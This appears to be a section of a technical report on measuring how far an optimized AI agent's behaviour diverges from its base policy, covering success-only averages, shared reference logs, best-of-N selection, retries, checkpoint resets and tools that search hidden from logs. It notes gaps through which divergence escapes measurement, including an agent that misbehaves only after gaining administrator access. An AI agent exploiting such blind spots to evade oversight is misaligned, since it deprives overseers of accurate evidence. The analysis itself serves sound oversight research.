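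The −0.40 is the negative of the divergence in the opposite direction, with the base policy first. That divergence is also a valid measure, and Xie and colleagues use it because they can estimate it from runs they made before updating a model. In their teams, several models take turns in one conversation, so updating one model changes what the others will read and makes the earlier runs out of date. The penalty in the paper's guarantee grows with the square of the number of models if trainers keep using runs from before the first update, but only in proportion to that number if they make new runs after every update. For four models with equal limits on how much each may change, using the old runs makes the penalty 2.5 times as large. The penalty is a worst-case bound, so the actual loss may be smaller.

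Using only successful runs produces the 0.07. Let $S$ be the event that a run succeeds, and let $P_S$ and $P_{0,S}$ be the distributions of the two agents' successful runs. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\ln\frac{P(\tau)}{P_0(\tau)}\,\Big|\,S\Big]=D(P_S\,\|\,P_{0,S})+\ln\frac{P(S)}{P_0(S)}$$

The right side compares how the agents succeed and how often, but it leaves out how they behave when they fail. In the web shop it is 0.50 − 0.43. The average omits the failed patches, which make up 40% of the optimized agent's runs and have a log ratio of 1.61 each. In other examples, leaving out failures could raise the average instead. A harness that discards failed runs before logging them causes the same problem, but it is harder to notice, as the section on repeated attempts explains.

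### Estimates from shared reference runs

Direct measurement becomes laborious when comparing many agents. Comparing ten agents takes ten sets of runs, and all ten agents must score each set. Fujikawa and colleagues tested whether every agent could score one fixed set of logs instead.

To have something to test against, the researchers first measured the divergences directly. They ran eight open-weight models, with 8 billion to 117 billion parameters, in the same simple harness on 1,000 tasks from ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents do chores through text commands. All eight models had completed runs for 988 of the tasks, giving 7,904 runs and 187,961 steps. Every model then scored every run. For each pair of models, the researchers averaged the log ratio over each model's own runs and took the mean of the two directions, which gave 28 divergences.

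The paper plots these 28 values but doesn't list them. The averages would have included any negative log ratios, but the paper reports that none occurred, which suggests that the models behave very differently. Two nearly identical agents would produce negative log ratios in almost half of their runs.

The estimate from shared logs relies on an approximation. The average of $e^{-d}$ under $\pi$ is 1, because it adds up the base policy's probabilities. If $d$ is small, expanding the exponential gives

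$$1\approx 1-\mathbb{E}[d]+\tfrac12\mathbb{E}[d^2],\qquad\text{so}\qquad D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}[d]\approx\tfrac12\mathbb{E}[d^2]$$

The squares are useful because their average depends much less on which agent made the runs. The average of $d$ changes sign when the runs come from the base policy, as the web-shop table shows, but the average of $d^2$ hardly changes if the policies are similar. We can therefore average the squares over runs that neither agent made.

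Fujikawa and colleagues tried two versions. The step version squares the log ratio at each step and adds up the squares, while the trajectory version adds up the log ratios over the whole run and squares the total. They centred the scores by subtracting each model's average log-probability, so that a model's general level of confidence would not affect the comparison. In this test, the shared logs were the pooled runs of all eight models.

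| Version | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation | Typical error (nats) | Median overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step, centred | 0.90 | 0.95 | 2,056 | 7.5 times |
| Step, not centred | 0.83 | 0.92 | 3,773 | – |
| Trajectory, centred | 0.86 | 0.94 | 29,792 | 74 times |
| Trajectory, not centred | 0.77 | 0.92 | 72,014 | – |

The typical error is the root mean square difference between the estimated and measured values. Both versions put the 28 pairs in nearly the right order, but their estimates in nats are too inaccurate to use. If every estimate were too large by exactly the median factor, the measured divergences would be roughly 300 to 400 nats, or 13 to 17 nats per step.

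An example shows why the estimates are so high. Suppose an optimized agent chooses a certain action 99.9% of the time and the base policy chooses it 0.1% of the time. The log ratio is either 6.9 or −6.9, the true divergence is 6.9 nats, and half the squared log ratio is 23.9. Over 20 such steps, the true total is 138 nats. The step version adds up the half-squares and gives 477, which is 3.5 times too large. The trajectory version takes half the square of the summed log ratio, which is about 138, and gives about 9,500, which is 69 times too large.

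Collecting more logs doesn't remove the overestimate. Fujikawa and colleagues repeated the calculation on random subsets of 100 to 3,200 reference runs. The scatter between repetitions fell from about 7% to 1%, but the median overestimate stayed at about 7.5 for the step version and between 72 and 74 for the trajectory version. Most of the error comes from applying an approximation meant for small differences to large ones.

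When the policies are nearly identical, the approximation's error has a guaranteed bound. In the earlier case, log-probabilities differ by at most 0.1 over at most 200 steps, so the true divergence is at most 1 nat. If no event's probability differs by more than 0.1 between the reference runs and either agent's own runs, the step version without centring is within 0.13 nats of the true value, apart from sampling error. That could be accurate enough for checking a small update to a model, but we must already know that the update was small, which the shared logs can't establish by themselves.

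The reference runs also have to visit the situations where the agents differ. If an agent misbehaves only after it gains administrator access, and no agent gains that access in the reference runs, it will look the same as its base. Changing the reference runs had some effect even in the main experiment. The rank correlation fell from 0.95 to 0.88 when Fujikawa and colleagues took the same 28 distances from a larger study, whose reference runs came from only two models and whose scoring allowed invalid commands.

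In that larger study of 100 models, the researchers used 500 reference runs to predict each model's ALFWorld success rate from the known results of the others. The predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the true rates, compared with 0.63 for predictions from model size. Models that were close together also tended to issue similar sequences of commands. On a set of web-browsing tasks, however, model size was the better predictor. The distances are useful for finding similar agents among many candidates. For comparing one optimized agent with its own base, running the optimized agent makes more sense because it takes only one set of runs.

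### A trained agent on Terminal-Bench

The Terminal-Bench totals from Zhu and colleagues, about 228 nats for the trained model and 26 for its base, are averages over successful runs only. The log ratio grows steadily as a run proceeds, although the trained model's commands are almost as ordinary under the base policy as the base model's own, with average negative log-probabilities of 12.20 and 10.25. (The paper describes these as per-token figures, but its formula adds up all the tokens in a command. A model whose own tokens had an average of 10.25 would be giving them probabilities of around one in 28,000.)

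The total is large partly because runs are long and it includes the model's reasoning as well as its commands. The benchmark allowed up to 50 turns, so 228 nats is at least 4.6 per turn. If each turn in a 50-turn run contained 500 tokens, the average would be about 0.009 nats per token. A typical token would then be about 1% more probable under the trained model than under the base, a difference too small to notice in a single command.

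The other part is that 12.20 and 10.25 don't measure divergence. The average negative log-probability of the trained agent's actions under the base policy is

$$-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\ln\pi_0(a\mid h)\big]=H(\pi)+D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the trained agent's choice. If training makes the agent less random, $H(\pi)$ falls and can hide a large divergence. Suppose the base picks evenly among 1,000 equivalent commands and the trained agent always types the same one of them. Every command from either agent then has a negative log-probability of 6.9 under the base. The two averages are identical, yet the trained agent is 6.9 nats from its base at every step.

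Longer runs accumulate larger totals, so the researchers also paired trained-model runs with base-model runs on the same task when their token counts differed by at most 10%. Across 193 pairs on Terminal-Bench, the trained model's log ratios were 185.9 nats higher on average. Across 283 pairs on BFCL, a benchmark of tool calls, they were 805.8 nats higher. Both confidence intervals exclude zero, so length doesn't explain the gap.

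Computed over all runs of both agents, without matching them on length, this difference would estimate the sum of the divergences from trained to base and from base to trained. Half of it, a rough average of the two directions, is 93 nats on Terminal-Bench and 403 nats on BFCL. Matching drops runs that have no counterpart of similar length, so these numbers indicate only the approximate scale.

What would 228 nats on successful runs imply for the divergence over all runs? The identity for successful runs applies equally to failed ones, and it shows that the average log ratio on failures can't fall below $\ln\big(P(F)/P_0(F)\big)$, where $F$ is the event that a run fails. If the trained agent succeeded in 20% of runs and the base in 10%, the total would be at least

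$$0.2\times 228+0.8\,\ln\frac{0.8}{0.9}\approx 45.5\ \text{nats}$$

It could also be well above 228 if the failed runs differ from the base more than the successful ones do. These success rates are only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that the researchers scored each action with the probabilities the agent sampled from.

The figure for the base model casts doubt on that assumption. Restricting the average to successful runs could explain a positive value, but only up to a limit. By the same identity with the two agents swapped, the average over successful base runs is at most $\ln\big(P(S)/P_0(S)\big)$. Even if the trained agent succeeded a hundred times as often as the base, that limit would be only 4.6 nats. A value of 26 would require it to succeed about 200 billion times as often.

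The sampling settings are the most likely cause. Zhu and colleagues generated their evaluation runs at temperature 0.6 with top-p 0.9, but they don't give the settings for scoring. Suppose they scored at temperature 1, and that at some position the base model gives its most likely token a probability of 0.9 and the trained model gives the same token 0.99. The base model then always samples that token, because top-p removes all the others, and the log ratio is always $\ln(0.99/0.9)$, or about 0.095. About 270 such tokens would add up to 26 nats. The same effect could inflate the 228 for the trained model, by an amount we can't work out from the published figures. It would partly cancel in the difference between the two sets of runs, so I'd trust the 185.9 more.

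Comparing the log-ratio estimate with the per-step KL estimate would have revealed this mismatch between sampling and scoring settings, because the difference between the two would not have averaged to zero. Generating the runs at temperature 1 without top-p would prevent the mismatch, but the result would then describe an agent with different settings from the deployed one. To measure the agent as deployed, analysts should score it with its real temperature and top-p and leave the base policy untruncated, so that the divergence stays finite.

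## Repeated attempts and resets: when luck is selected

The estimates so far assume that an agent makes one run at each task and that the log holds every run. Many harnesses instead run the agent several times and keep the best result, restart it after a failure, or return it to an earlier point to try again. Even if the agent is identical to the base policy and the server treats both alike, the results they keep are luckier than ordinary runs. This luck shows up in the environment terms of the chain rule.

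### Keeping the best of four runs

Suppose the web-shop agent has two ways to fix a site that is down. Restarting the database works with probability 0.2, and clearing the cache works with probability 0.1. The agent picks each fix half the time, so 15% of its runs succeed. The harness starts four independent runs from the same state. It keeps a successful run if there is one and a failed run otherwise.

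At least one of the four runs succeeds with probability $1-0.85^4$, or 0.478. The harness keeps ordinary successes and ordinary failures, and changes only their proportions.

| Run | Probability in one ordinary run | Probability in the kept run | Log ratio (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart, works | 0.10 | 0.319 | 1.159 |
| Restart, fails | 0.40 | 0.246 | −0.488 |
| Clear cache, works | 0.05 | 0.159 | 1.159 |
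| Clear cache, fails | 0.45 | 0.276 | −0.488 |

The total divergence of the kept run from an ordinary run is

$$0.478\times1.159-0.522\times0.488=0.299\ \text{nats}$$

The kept run restarts the database with probability 0.564 instead of 0.5, so the action term is

$$0.564\ln\frac{0.564}{0.5}+0.436\ln\frac{0.436}{0.5}=0.008$$

The environment terms account for the other 0.291 nats. Among kept runs, a restart appears to work 56% of the time instead of 20%, and clearing the cache 37% of the time instead of 10%. No policy could match the kept results in a single run, because even an agent that always restarted the database would succeed only 20% of the time. An agent that copied the mix of actions in the kept runs would succeed 15.6% of the time.

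For any task and score, the best of $N$ independent runs of an agent diverges from a single run of that agent by at most $\ln N-(N-1)/N$ nats. Let $u$ be the share of ordinary runs that score below a given run. If no two runs tie, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1 for an ordinary run and has density $Nu^{N-1}$ for the best of $N$. The divergence is then the average of $\ln(Nu^{N-1})$ under the second density, which equals this bound. Ties can only lower the divergence. For four runs the bound is 0.64 nats, and the example falls well below it because its runs have only two possible scores. For a thousand runs the bound is 5.9 nats.

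### The selection term

Usually the agent has also changed from its base. Let $P$ be the distribution of its ordinary runs and $P_{\text{kept}}$ the distribution of the runs that the harness keeps. If both policies face the same kernel, then

$$D(P_{\text{kept}}\,\|\,P_0)=\underbrace{D(P_{\text{kept}}\,\|\,P)}_{\text{selection term}}+\mathbb{E}_{\text{kept}}\Big[\sum_t\ln\frac{\pi(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_0(a_t\mid h_t)}\Big]$$

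The last part is the usual log-ratio estimate, averaged over the kept runs only. When the harness keeps every run that passes a fixed test and discards the rest, the selection term is the logarithm of the ratio of runs made to runs kept.

This works even when a harness deletes failed runs before anyone logs them. In the two-decision web-shop example, 60% of the optimized agent's runs succeed, and those successful runs have an average log ratio of 0.07 nats. The selection term is $\ln(1/0.6)$, or 0.51 nats, so the results that the harness passes on are 0.58 nats from the base policy's ordinary runs. An analyst who had only the kept logs would report 0.07. To calculate the missing 0.51, the analyst also needs to know how many runs were deleted, so a harness should record every launch even if it stores nothing else.

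The 0.58 is lower than the 0.69 nats for all of this agent's runs because it leaves out the failed patches. If those patches went to the live server, customers still experienced them, so 0.69 is the right figure for what the agent did. The 0.58 describes only the results someone receives afterwards.

### Who makes the retry

If a single action succeeds with probability 0.1 and the agent can make up to 16 attempts, stopping at the first success, the chance of ending with a success is $1-0.9^{16}$, or about 0.815.

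If the harness makes the retries, the agent has no choices that could differ from the base policy's, and the action terms are zero. But compared with one ordinary attempt, the kept result has a divergence of

$$0.815\ln\frac{0.815}{0.1}+0.185\ln\frac{0.185}{0.9}=1.42\ \text{nats}$$

If the agent makes the retries, each one is an action to which both policies assign a probability. Suppose the optimized agent always tries again after a failure and the base policy does so half the time. Each retry then adds $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats. The agent makes $0.9+0.9^2+\dots+0.9^{15}$ retries on average, which is 7.15, so the action terms add up to 4.95 nats on average.

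The divergence depends heavily on how often the base policy retries. If it retried nine times in ten, the same optimized agent would be only 0.75 nats away, and if it never retried, the divergence would be infinite.

The numbers also depend on whether the record contains all attempts or only the last one. In the last two rows of the table, the base policy retries half the time.

| Who retries | Record | Compared with | Action terms | Environment terms |
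|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | All attempts | Base in the same harness | 0 | 0 |
| Harness | Kept attempt | One attempt by the base | 0 | 1.42 |
| Agent | All attempts | All of the base's attempts | 4.95 | 0 |
| Agent | Last attempt | The base's last attempt | 0 | 0.95 |

The first row is zero because the same restart rule applies to both sides of the comparison. That comparison is useful only if the evidence about the base policy also comes from the retrying harness. If testers watched single runs of the base policy, the second row applies.

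In the last row, the effect of the agent's choices shows up in the environment terms. Every final attempt contains the same action, and only its success rate differs. The base policy ends with a success 18% of the time and the optimized agent 81% of the time, so the environment appears to favour the optimized agent. Dropping part of a record can never raise a KL divergence, so the last row can't exceed the third. The 4 nats lost come from the failed attempts. The optimized agent averages 7.3 failed attempts per run, and the base policy 1.6. If each failure takes the shop offline for a minute, the record of the last attempt leaves out most of the damage.

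A retry that the agent chooses belongs in the action terms, so the log needs to include every attempt, including the failed ones. The log should also include every attempt when the harness retries and failed attempts have lasting effects. If only the kept result of the harness's retries matters, the analyst can score that result and add the selection term. Tools whose retries are hidden from both the agent and the harness raise the same problem, which the next section covers.

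### Randomness as a schedule

Randomness in the environment is easier to analyse if we imagine drawing it all in advance. Sakib calls such a draw a schedule. In his simulated back office, the schedule specifies which tool calls fail, which reads return old data and whether the grader misreports the result. Once the schedule $\omega$ is fixed, the agent's actions determine every observation.

Let $\mu(\omega)$ be the schedule's ordinary distribution. Suppose a developer picks schedules from another distribution, $\nu(\omega)$, and the agent sees only its usual history. If the record includes the schedule, the chain rule gives

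$$D=D(\nu\,\|\,\mu)+\sum_t\mathbb{E}\Big[D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid h_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid h_t)\big)\Big]$$

The first term, the schedule term, is the divergence added by choosing seeds, the numbers from which a simulator generates its random draws. Suppose the risky patch works on 200 of 1,000 seeds and a developer demonstrates the web-shop agent only on those 200. The schedule term is then $\ln 5$, or 1.61 nats. Choosing the patch more often than the base policy does adds 0.51 nats, for a total of 2.12.

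The divergence between the trajectories alone is only 1.32 nats. Half of the agent's runs are rollbacks, where the seed makes no difference, but the schedule term still counts the favourable seed in those runs. So the divergence with schedules included is an upper bound on the divergence between trajectories.

Fixing seeds is different from choosing them by their results. Sakib evaluates every version of his agent on the same seeds, set separately for each task. The schedule term cancels because both sides use the same seeds, although the result may still depend on which seeds were used. If a developer tries an agent on 1,000 seeds and publishes the best 200 runs, the selection also favours the agent's own lucky choices. The counts again set a limit. Since one run in five is published, no kind of run can be more than five times as common among the published runs as among those tried, so the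 selection adds at most $\ln 5$.

Sharing one schedule among several runs also leaves less luck to select. Suppose the four runs in the first example share a schedule that settles in advance whether a restart works and, independently, whether clearing the cache works. Runs that try the same fix then get the same result. The chance that at least one run succeeds falls from 48% to 26%, and the kept run's divergence falls from 0.299 to 0.044 nats. Sakib saw a similar effect in training, where the agent made eight runs at each task. All eight received the same reward in 52–54% of groups with a shared schedule, compared with about 13% with separate schedules.

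The schedule also includes the grader's mistakes. In one of Sakib's tests, the grader marked a correct result as a failure one time in ten. Rewards differed within 55.8% of the groups in which all eight runs were correct and had separate schedules. Keeping the best-scoring runs in those groups would select only for luck with the grader.

### How much of the reward is luck

Sakib measures the part of the outcome that comes from the schedule with what he calls the luck share. For one task and one fixed policy with reward $R$, it is

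$$\lambda=\frac{\mathrm{Var}_\omega\big(\mathbb{E}[R\mid\omega]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}$$

The numerator measures how much the average reward changes from one schedule to another. The denominator is the variance of the reward over all runs. A luck share of 0 means that every schedule gives the same average reward, and a luck share of 1 means that the schedule fully determines the reward. The luck share is also the correlation between the rewards of two runs that share a schedule.

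To estimate how much of the variation in reward comes from the schedule, Sakib drew eight schedules for each of 16 tasks and ran the agent eight times on each schedule. Each schedule's average reward covers only eight runs, so the averages would differ somewhat even if the schedules had no effect. The estimator therefore subtracts the variation expected from the agent's own choices, and sets the result to zero if it is negative.

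The agent was a 2-billion-parameter model, and a quarter of the eligible tool calls were subject to a fault. Across six training runs, the luck share rose from between 0.33 and 0.38 at the start of training to between 0.44 and 0.53 after 100 steps. One plausible reason is that a more competent agent makes fewer mistakes of its own, so faults account for a larger share of the remaining failures.

These figures come from a simulator that Sakib calibrated to make luck matter, and we shouldn't expect the same luck share elsewhere. Setting negative estimates to zero also produces a luck share of about 0.03 when the true value is zero, but this bias is small compared with the measured values.

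The rest of the variance includes the interaction between the agent and the schedule as well as skill. A run may survive a fault only because the agent happened to take a route that avoided it. The luck share can also differ widely from the environment's part of the KL divergence. In the example with two fixes, if a schedule determines independently whether each fix works, the luck share is 0.49. But when the harness keeps the best of four runs on separate schedules, the environment terms account for 97% of the divergence.

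A low luck share doesn't show that selecting among runs leaves the environment terms small, because the luck share uses hindsight and the chain rule doesn't. Suppose a restart works on a particular schedule and clearing the cache doesn't. The agent's random choice then decides the reward, so the luck share assigns that variation to the agent. The chain rule compares actions given what the agent had seen, and before acting the agent couldn't have known which fix would work.

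### What repeated evaluations measure

Repeated runs on real software tasks show how much selecting among attempts can change the result. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two harnesses at two temperature settings on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix reported bugs in real code. They ran each combination ten times on every task, for a total of 60,000 runs, and used the results to estimate the chance that at least one of five attempts at a task succeeds and the chance that all five do.

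| Agent | One attempt | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym harness | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 in the nano-agent harness | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed on 88% of them, and all five would succeed on only 0.5%. The real figures are much closer together because the agent almost always solves some tasks and almost never solves others, so a retry helps only on the tasks in between.

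The 52.9% is also the success rate the harness could reach if it always recognised a successful attempt. The benchmark's tests identify successful attempts afterwards, but someone using the agent on a new bug may not have such tests. With a perfect judge choosing among five attempts, the selection term for DeepSWE-preview, averaged over tasks, is between 0.07 and 0.81 nats. The lower bound follows from the change in the success rate, and the upper bound is the maximum possible for $N=5$.

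We don't know how much of the gain from 34.4% to 52.9% belongs in the environment terms, because each new attempt draws again from both the agent and the environment. Bjarnason and colleagues also ran the models at temperature 0, which in theory leaves only the environment's randomness. The results still varied. Qwen3-32B, for example, solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of tasks in the R2E-Gym harness. But temperature 0 doesn't isolate the environment, because rounding and the way servers batch requests can change which token a model picks. A token changed by rounding can also make a log ratio infinite, because in theory every token but one has probability 0 at temperature 0.

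In one study, repeated runs of the same task usually diverged early, often within the first few percent of tokens, counting both the tokens the model wrote and the text that tools returned. Recording whether the first difference was in a command or in a tool's reply would show whether the model or the environment started the divergence, but not how much each contributed afterwards.

Selection can also happen between whole evaluations. Qwen3-32B solved an average of 23.9% of tasks across ten evaluations in R2E-Gym at its usual temperature, with individual results ranging from 21.4% to 26.4%. A developer who published only the best of the ten would overstate the model's average by 2.5 percentage points because of luck.

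Some gains from repetition come mainly from the agent's own choices. *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (Li and Tao, 2026) compared one run with five attempts on four sets of tasks. In WikiSQL, the agent queries a database that it can't change. The same query should always return the same rows, so selecting the best run can't make the environment terms positive. The share of tasks solved rose from 39.2% with one run to 49.0% with five attempts. On Terminal-Bench, where commands alter the machine, it rose from 7.9% to 23.6%, and the gain may include luck. Neither comparison isolates the effect of repetition, because the single runs used temperature 0 and the five attempts used 0.9.

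Li and Tao introduced another kind of selection when they chose tasks from a third benchmark, which consists of questions about a knowledge graph. They sampled 69 questions, 60 that the single run had got wrong and 9 that it had got right, so the single run's score had to be 13.0%. Part of the rise to 31.9% with five attempts may only reflect their choice of mostly questions that the single run had got wrong.

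If later attempts are given a summary of what went wrong earlier, the attempts are no longer independent, so the ceiling for the best of $N$ runs doesn't apply. An analyst should treat the whole series as one long run in which the summaries are actions. In one test with five attempts, these summaries raised the WikiSQL score from 49.0% to 58.8%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

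### Restoring a checkpoint

A harness that can return to the middle of a run has much more to select from. Several systems published in 2026 make this practical. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) saves the changes in an agent's files and running processes after each step instead of copying the whole machine. It saves a checkpoint in about 11 milliseconds, while the agent is waiting for its model, and restores one in about 2 milliseconds. It can also fork a saved state into as many as 64 copies. On a search task that constantly returns to earlier states, DeltaBox spent 1–2% of its time managing those states, compared with 39–51% for existing systems.

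When checkpoints are easy to restore, selection can exceed the ceiling that applies to choosing among whole runs. Suppose a task has ten stages, each of which succeeds by chance with probability 1/2. A single run succeeds about 0.1% of the time, and keeping the best of four raises this to 0.4%. If the harness instead saves the state after every successful stage and allows four tries at the next one, the run succeeds 52% of the time. The surviving path is then 3.50 nats from an ordinary run, compared with a maximum of 0.64 for the best of four whole runs, and all of this divergence comes from the environment terms. The ceiling applies to each stage separately, so the possible total grows with the number of checkpoints.

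How to measure divergence when an agent goes back to an earlier state depends on who decides to go back. In *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the agent decides. It can call a rewind function, choose an earlier checkpoint, and write a note about what it has learned. The system then restores the files and the agent's context and adds the note. The call, the choice of checkpoint and the note are all actions, so they count towards the divergence. The agent's actions on the abandoned path count too, because the note depends on what happened there. The base policy needs access to the same function, or the divergence becomes infinite as soon as the optimized agent rewinds.

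If a harness uses the same fixed rule to return both agents to earlier states, the rule adds nothing to the divergence between their full records. The full record is a tree, and the analyst should count each action in it once, even if several branches share it. If the log contains only the surviving branch, the selection term has to cover every choice the harness made in producing that branch.

*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent, the harness and the user the same functions for saving a state, rolling back and forking. A log from such a system has to show who started each reset, because the agent's resets count as actions and a user's belong to the environment.

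### What a reset leaves behind

None of these systems can undo everything.

| System | What it restores | What it can leave changed |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | Processes and files in the managed code folder | Remote services and other files |
| AgentRewind | Files in the agent's workspace, and its context | Network requests, external services and programs outside the workspace |
| Planarian | Local files and processes, and supported remote changes | Remote changes that have no undo operation |

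Dong and colleagues say that operations such as a write to a remote database need cooperation from the service itself. Guo and colleagues provide some of that cooperation. When the agent changes a remote database through their system, the system stores the old values. A rollback then writes them back, in what they call a compensating action. This repairs the database, but it can't undo the effect on anyone who read the wrong value in the meantime.

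An incomplete reset can also distort the measurement. Guo and colleagues describe an agent that cleans records in a remote database and writes a local report about them. If a rollback restores only the local files, the report disappears but the database stays changed, so the agent's next attempt starts with records that its previous attempt altered. If the log holds only the second attempt, those alterations show up in the environment terms, as the effects of the unlogged parallel process did in the earlier example. A complete record of both attempts returns the terms to zero, whether or not the reset was complete.

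Whether a reset changes future luck depends on what the system saves. DeltaBox copies a running process, including its memory, so a program that keeps the state of its random-number generator in memory will produce the same draws in every copy unless something reseeds the generator. A system that saves only the disk and starts a fresh machine gives each branch new draws. Branches from one checkpoint may therefore share part of their schedule and draw the rest separately.

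### Training on selected branches

Developers also use restored checkpoints to produce training data. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPROUT*, save the disk and the agent's context after every turn of a coding task. If an attempt fails, the model reads the error messages from the tests, picks a checkpoint and writes the first turn of a new attempt from there. The agent continues from that turn without further help. With the model GPT-5.6 Luna, the search solved 85.8% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming jobs, compared with 42.5% for one attempt and 68.1% for four independent attempts.

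Luck seems to explain little of this gain. The search solved only 49.6% when Liu and colleagues restored a checkpoint and let the agent continue without the written first turn, and 53.1% when they hid the error messages and told the model only that the attempt had failed. These variants used fewer branches than the full method, so the comparisons aren't exact, but they suggest that the information from the tests mattered more than another draw from the environment.

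Training uses a group of eight attempts per task. Two start from the beginning, and three branch from each of those. If both original attempts fail, the model learns from the successful branches, and the first of these includes the path it inherited from the failed attempt. The training data omits the error analysis that led to each branch's first new turn, so the model learns to take the corrective step from the ordinary history alone.

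Divergence measured from these logs can come out too low. Suppose the model would take the corrective step 1% of the time given only the ordinary history, but always takes it after reading the error messages. The step is then $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats, from the model's ordinary behaviour. Scoring both policies on the ordinary history alone would miss this, because the agent did not sample the step from that history. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and describe their training objective as a surrogate. The correct action term compares the step's probability given the error messages, which is how the agent sampled it, with its probability under the base policy given the ordinary history.

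The trained model did better in later tests without the search. The table shows the share of tasks solved by Qwen3.8-27B.

| Training | SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7% | 37.2% | 49.4% |
| On independent attempts | 74.5% | 33.6% | 39.3% |
| On branched attempts | 84.3% | 40.7% | 64.0% |

The table has no error bars, and the 3.5-point gain over the untrained model on DeepSWE could be noise.

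In *TSR*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2026) select runs in a more random environment. One of their three tasks is FrozenLake, a grid game in which slippery ice can send the agent in an unintended direction. Their simplest method makes 32 runs from each starting position and trains on the best 16. Keeping half the runs can at most double any run's frequency, so the selection term is at most $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. They note that this method raises the chance of "luckier" runs without steering the decisions within them.

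At every turn, their strongest method, beam search, tries four moves from two partial runs and keeps the two with the best outcomes. A move can survive just because it slipped in a helpful direction. Each round of selection adds at most $\ln 2$ nats, so the limit over five turns is 3.47 nats.

Djuhera and colleagues report a much smaller KL divergence for this search, about 0.02 per step. This value compares the probabilities of choosing among the sampled moves before and after selection. It omits the environment terms, which capture how selection changes the results of those moves. They describe it as a local measure, not the divergence between whole runs.

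The larger of Djuhera and colleagues' two models reached the goal in 60.7% of FrozenLake games after training on the selected runs, compared with 48.7% for a model trained without the search. The tests used ordinary runs with no selection, so the gain didn't come from picking lucky runs during testing. Selecting harder eventually lowered the success rate. With 30 partial runs to choose from instead of two, it fell to 45.1%, and the reported KL rose to about 0.48 per step. The researchers attribute the fall to training data that had moved too far from the model's own behaviour. Wider searches also have more lucky slips to choose from, but the reported KL covers only the choice of moves, so it can't show whether those slips contributed.

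As with the imitators of lucky runs discussed earlier, the selection term of the training data doesn't carry over to the trained agent. Developers should use fresh logs of the agent's own runs to measure how far it has moved from the base policy, and add a selection term only if the harness also selects among runs when people use the agent.

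## Tools that search on the agent's behalf

A harness selects among whole runs, but a tool can do the same kind of selection during a run, within a single call. Suppose the web shop's agent also plans deliveries and can call a solver, a program that generates about a million ($2^{20}$) random routes and returns the shortest. If the base policy calls the solver in one run out of 100 and the optimized agent always calls it, the action term is $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats (6.6 bits). If the base policy also always calls it, the action term is zero, even though the route is still the shortest of about a million.

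*Measuring Optimization Power*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposes a way to measure the solver's contribution. Optimization power, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of one over the probability that a random choice among the possible outcomes would be at least as good as the actual one. A route in the top one in $2^{20}$ (about a million) therefore scores 20 bits. If the solver's output is treated as the best of $2^{20}$ random routes, its KL divergence from a single random route is a little smaller, at 12.9 nats or 18.6 bits by the formula for the best of $N$, because the best of that many routes falls outside the top one in $2^{20}$ about 37% of the time.

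### The same tool or a different one

If both policies always call the same solver, the correct distance between them is zero. The environment terms cancel, and testers who watched the base policy have already seen what the solver's routes do. The figure is misleading only if someone treats it as the amount of optimization behind the result, as some researchers do with KL divergence. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) describes experiments in which Gao and colleagues trained models on a simplified reward and used the divergence from the base policy to measure how much optimization had occurred. That works if the base policy does little optimizing of its own. But if the base policy already relies on a powerful solver, an agent can be zero nats from it and still produce one-in-a-million results on every task.

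Many search agents train under a penalty with the same property. *DSPO* (2025) treats the search engine as part of the environment and penalises KL divergence from a reference policy, so a better search engine could improve every answer without raising the penalty.

The count itself is wrong when the tool, or a filter on its output, differs between the two distributions. *Search-GRT* (2026) adds such a filter during training. It uses the known answers to restrict the search engine to highly relevant documents, so that the agent learns from better material. Suppose the ordinary engine returns a useful passage in 30% of searches and the filtered engine does so in 90%. The environment term is then at least

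$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.3}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.7}=0.79\ \text{nats}$$

per search, or about 4 nats over five searches. An analyst who compared these training runs with base runs on the ordinary engine, and summed only the action terms, would miss all of it. If the engine always returns the same passages for the same query, the term is infinite as soon as the filter changes a result, because the ordinary engine could never have returned the new one. As with agents trained on selected runs, the remedy is to measure fresh runs on the ordinary engine.

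### Sub-agents

When an agent delegates to another model, its log normally holds the request and the reply, but not the other model's steps or the attempts it discarded. For example, a sub-agent asked for the smallest fix might try fifty fixes in a sandbox and report one.

*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) trains two models together, a searcher that issues queries and a generator that writes the answer. The generator's prompt contains the question and the retrieved documents, but not the queries. If training improves the searcher, an analyst who has only the generator's records will see more useful documents and will have to attribute the change to the environment. The analyst therefore needs to log the searcher's tokens as actions, as with the web-shop agent's copy of itself.

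### Search and ranking services

With a search service, the log holds the query and the passages returned, but usually not the passages the service rejected, the version of its ranking model, or any filter on the results. The service can do a very large amount of selection, none of which is counted in the action terms. A random choice of three passages from a million would match the best three once in $1.7\times10^{17}$ tries, so a service that returns the best three has done 57 bits of selection on Yudkowsky's measure.

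*Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) reports that giving search agents a more complete collection of documents improved performance by more than the differences between training algorithms. Two agents tested on different collections may therefore differ mostly because of the collections rather than their training. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026), which trains search agents on fictional worlds, uses the same retrieval model throughout and always returns three documents, so any difference in how well the skills transfer comes from the training environment.

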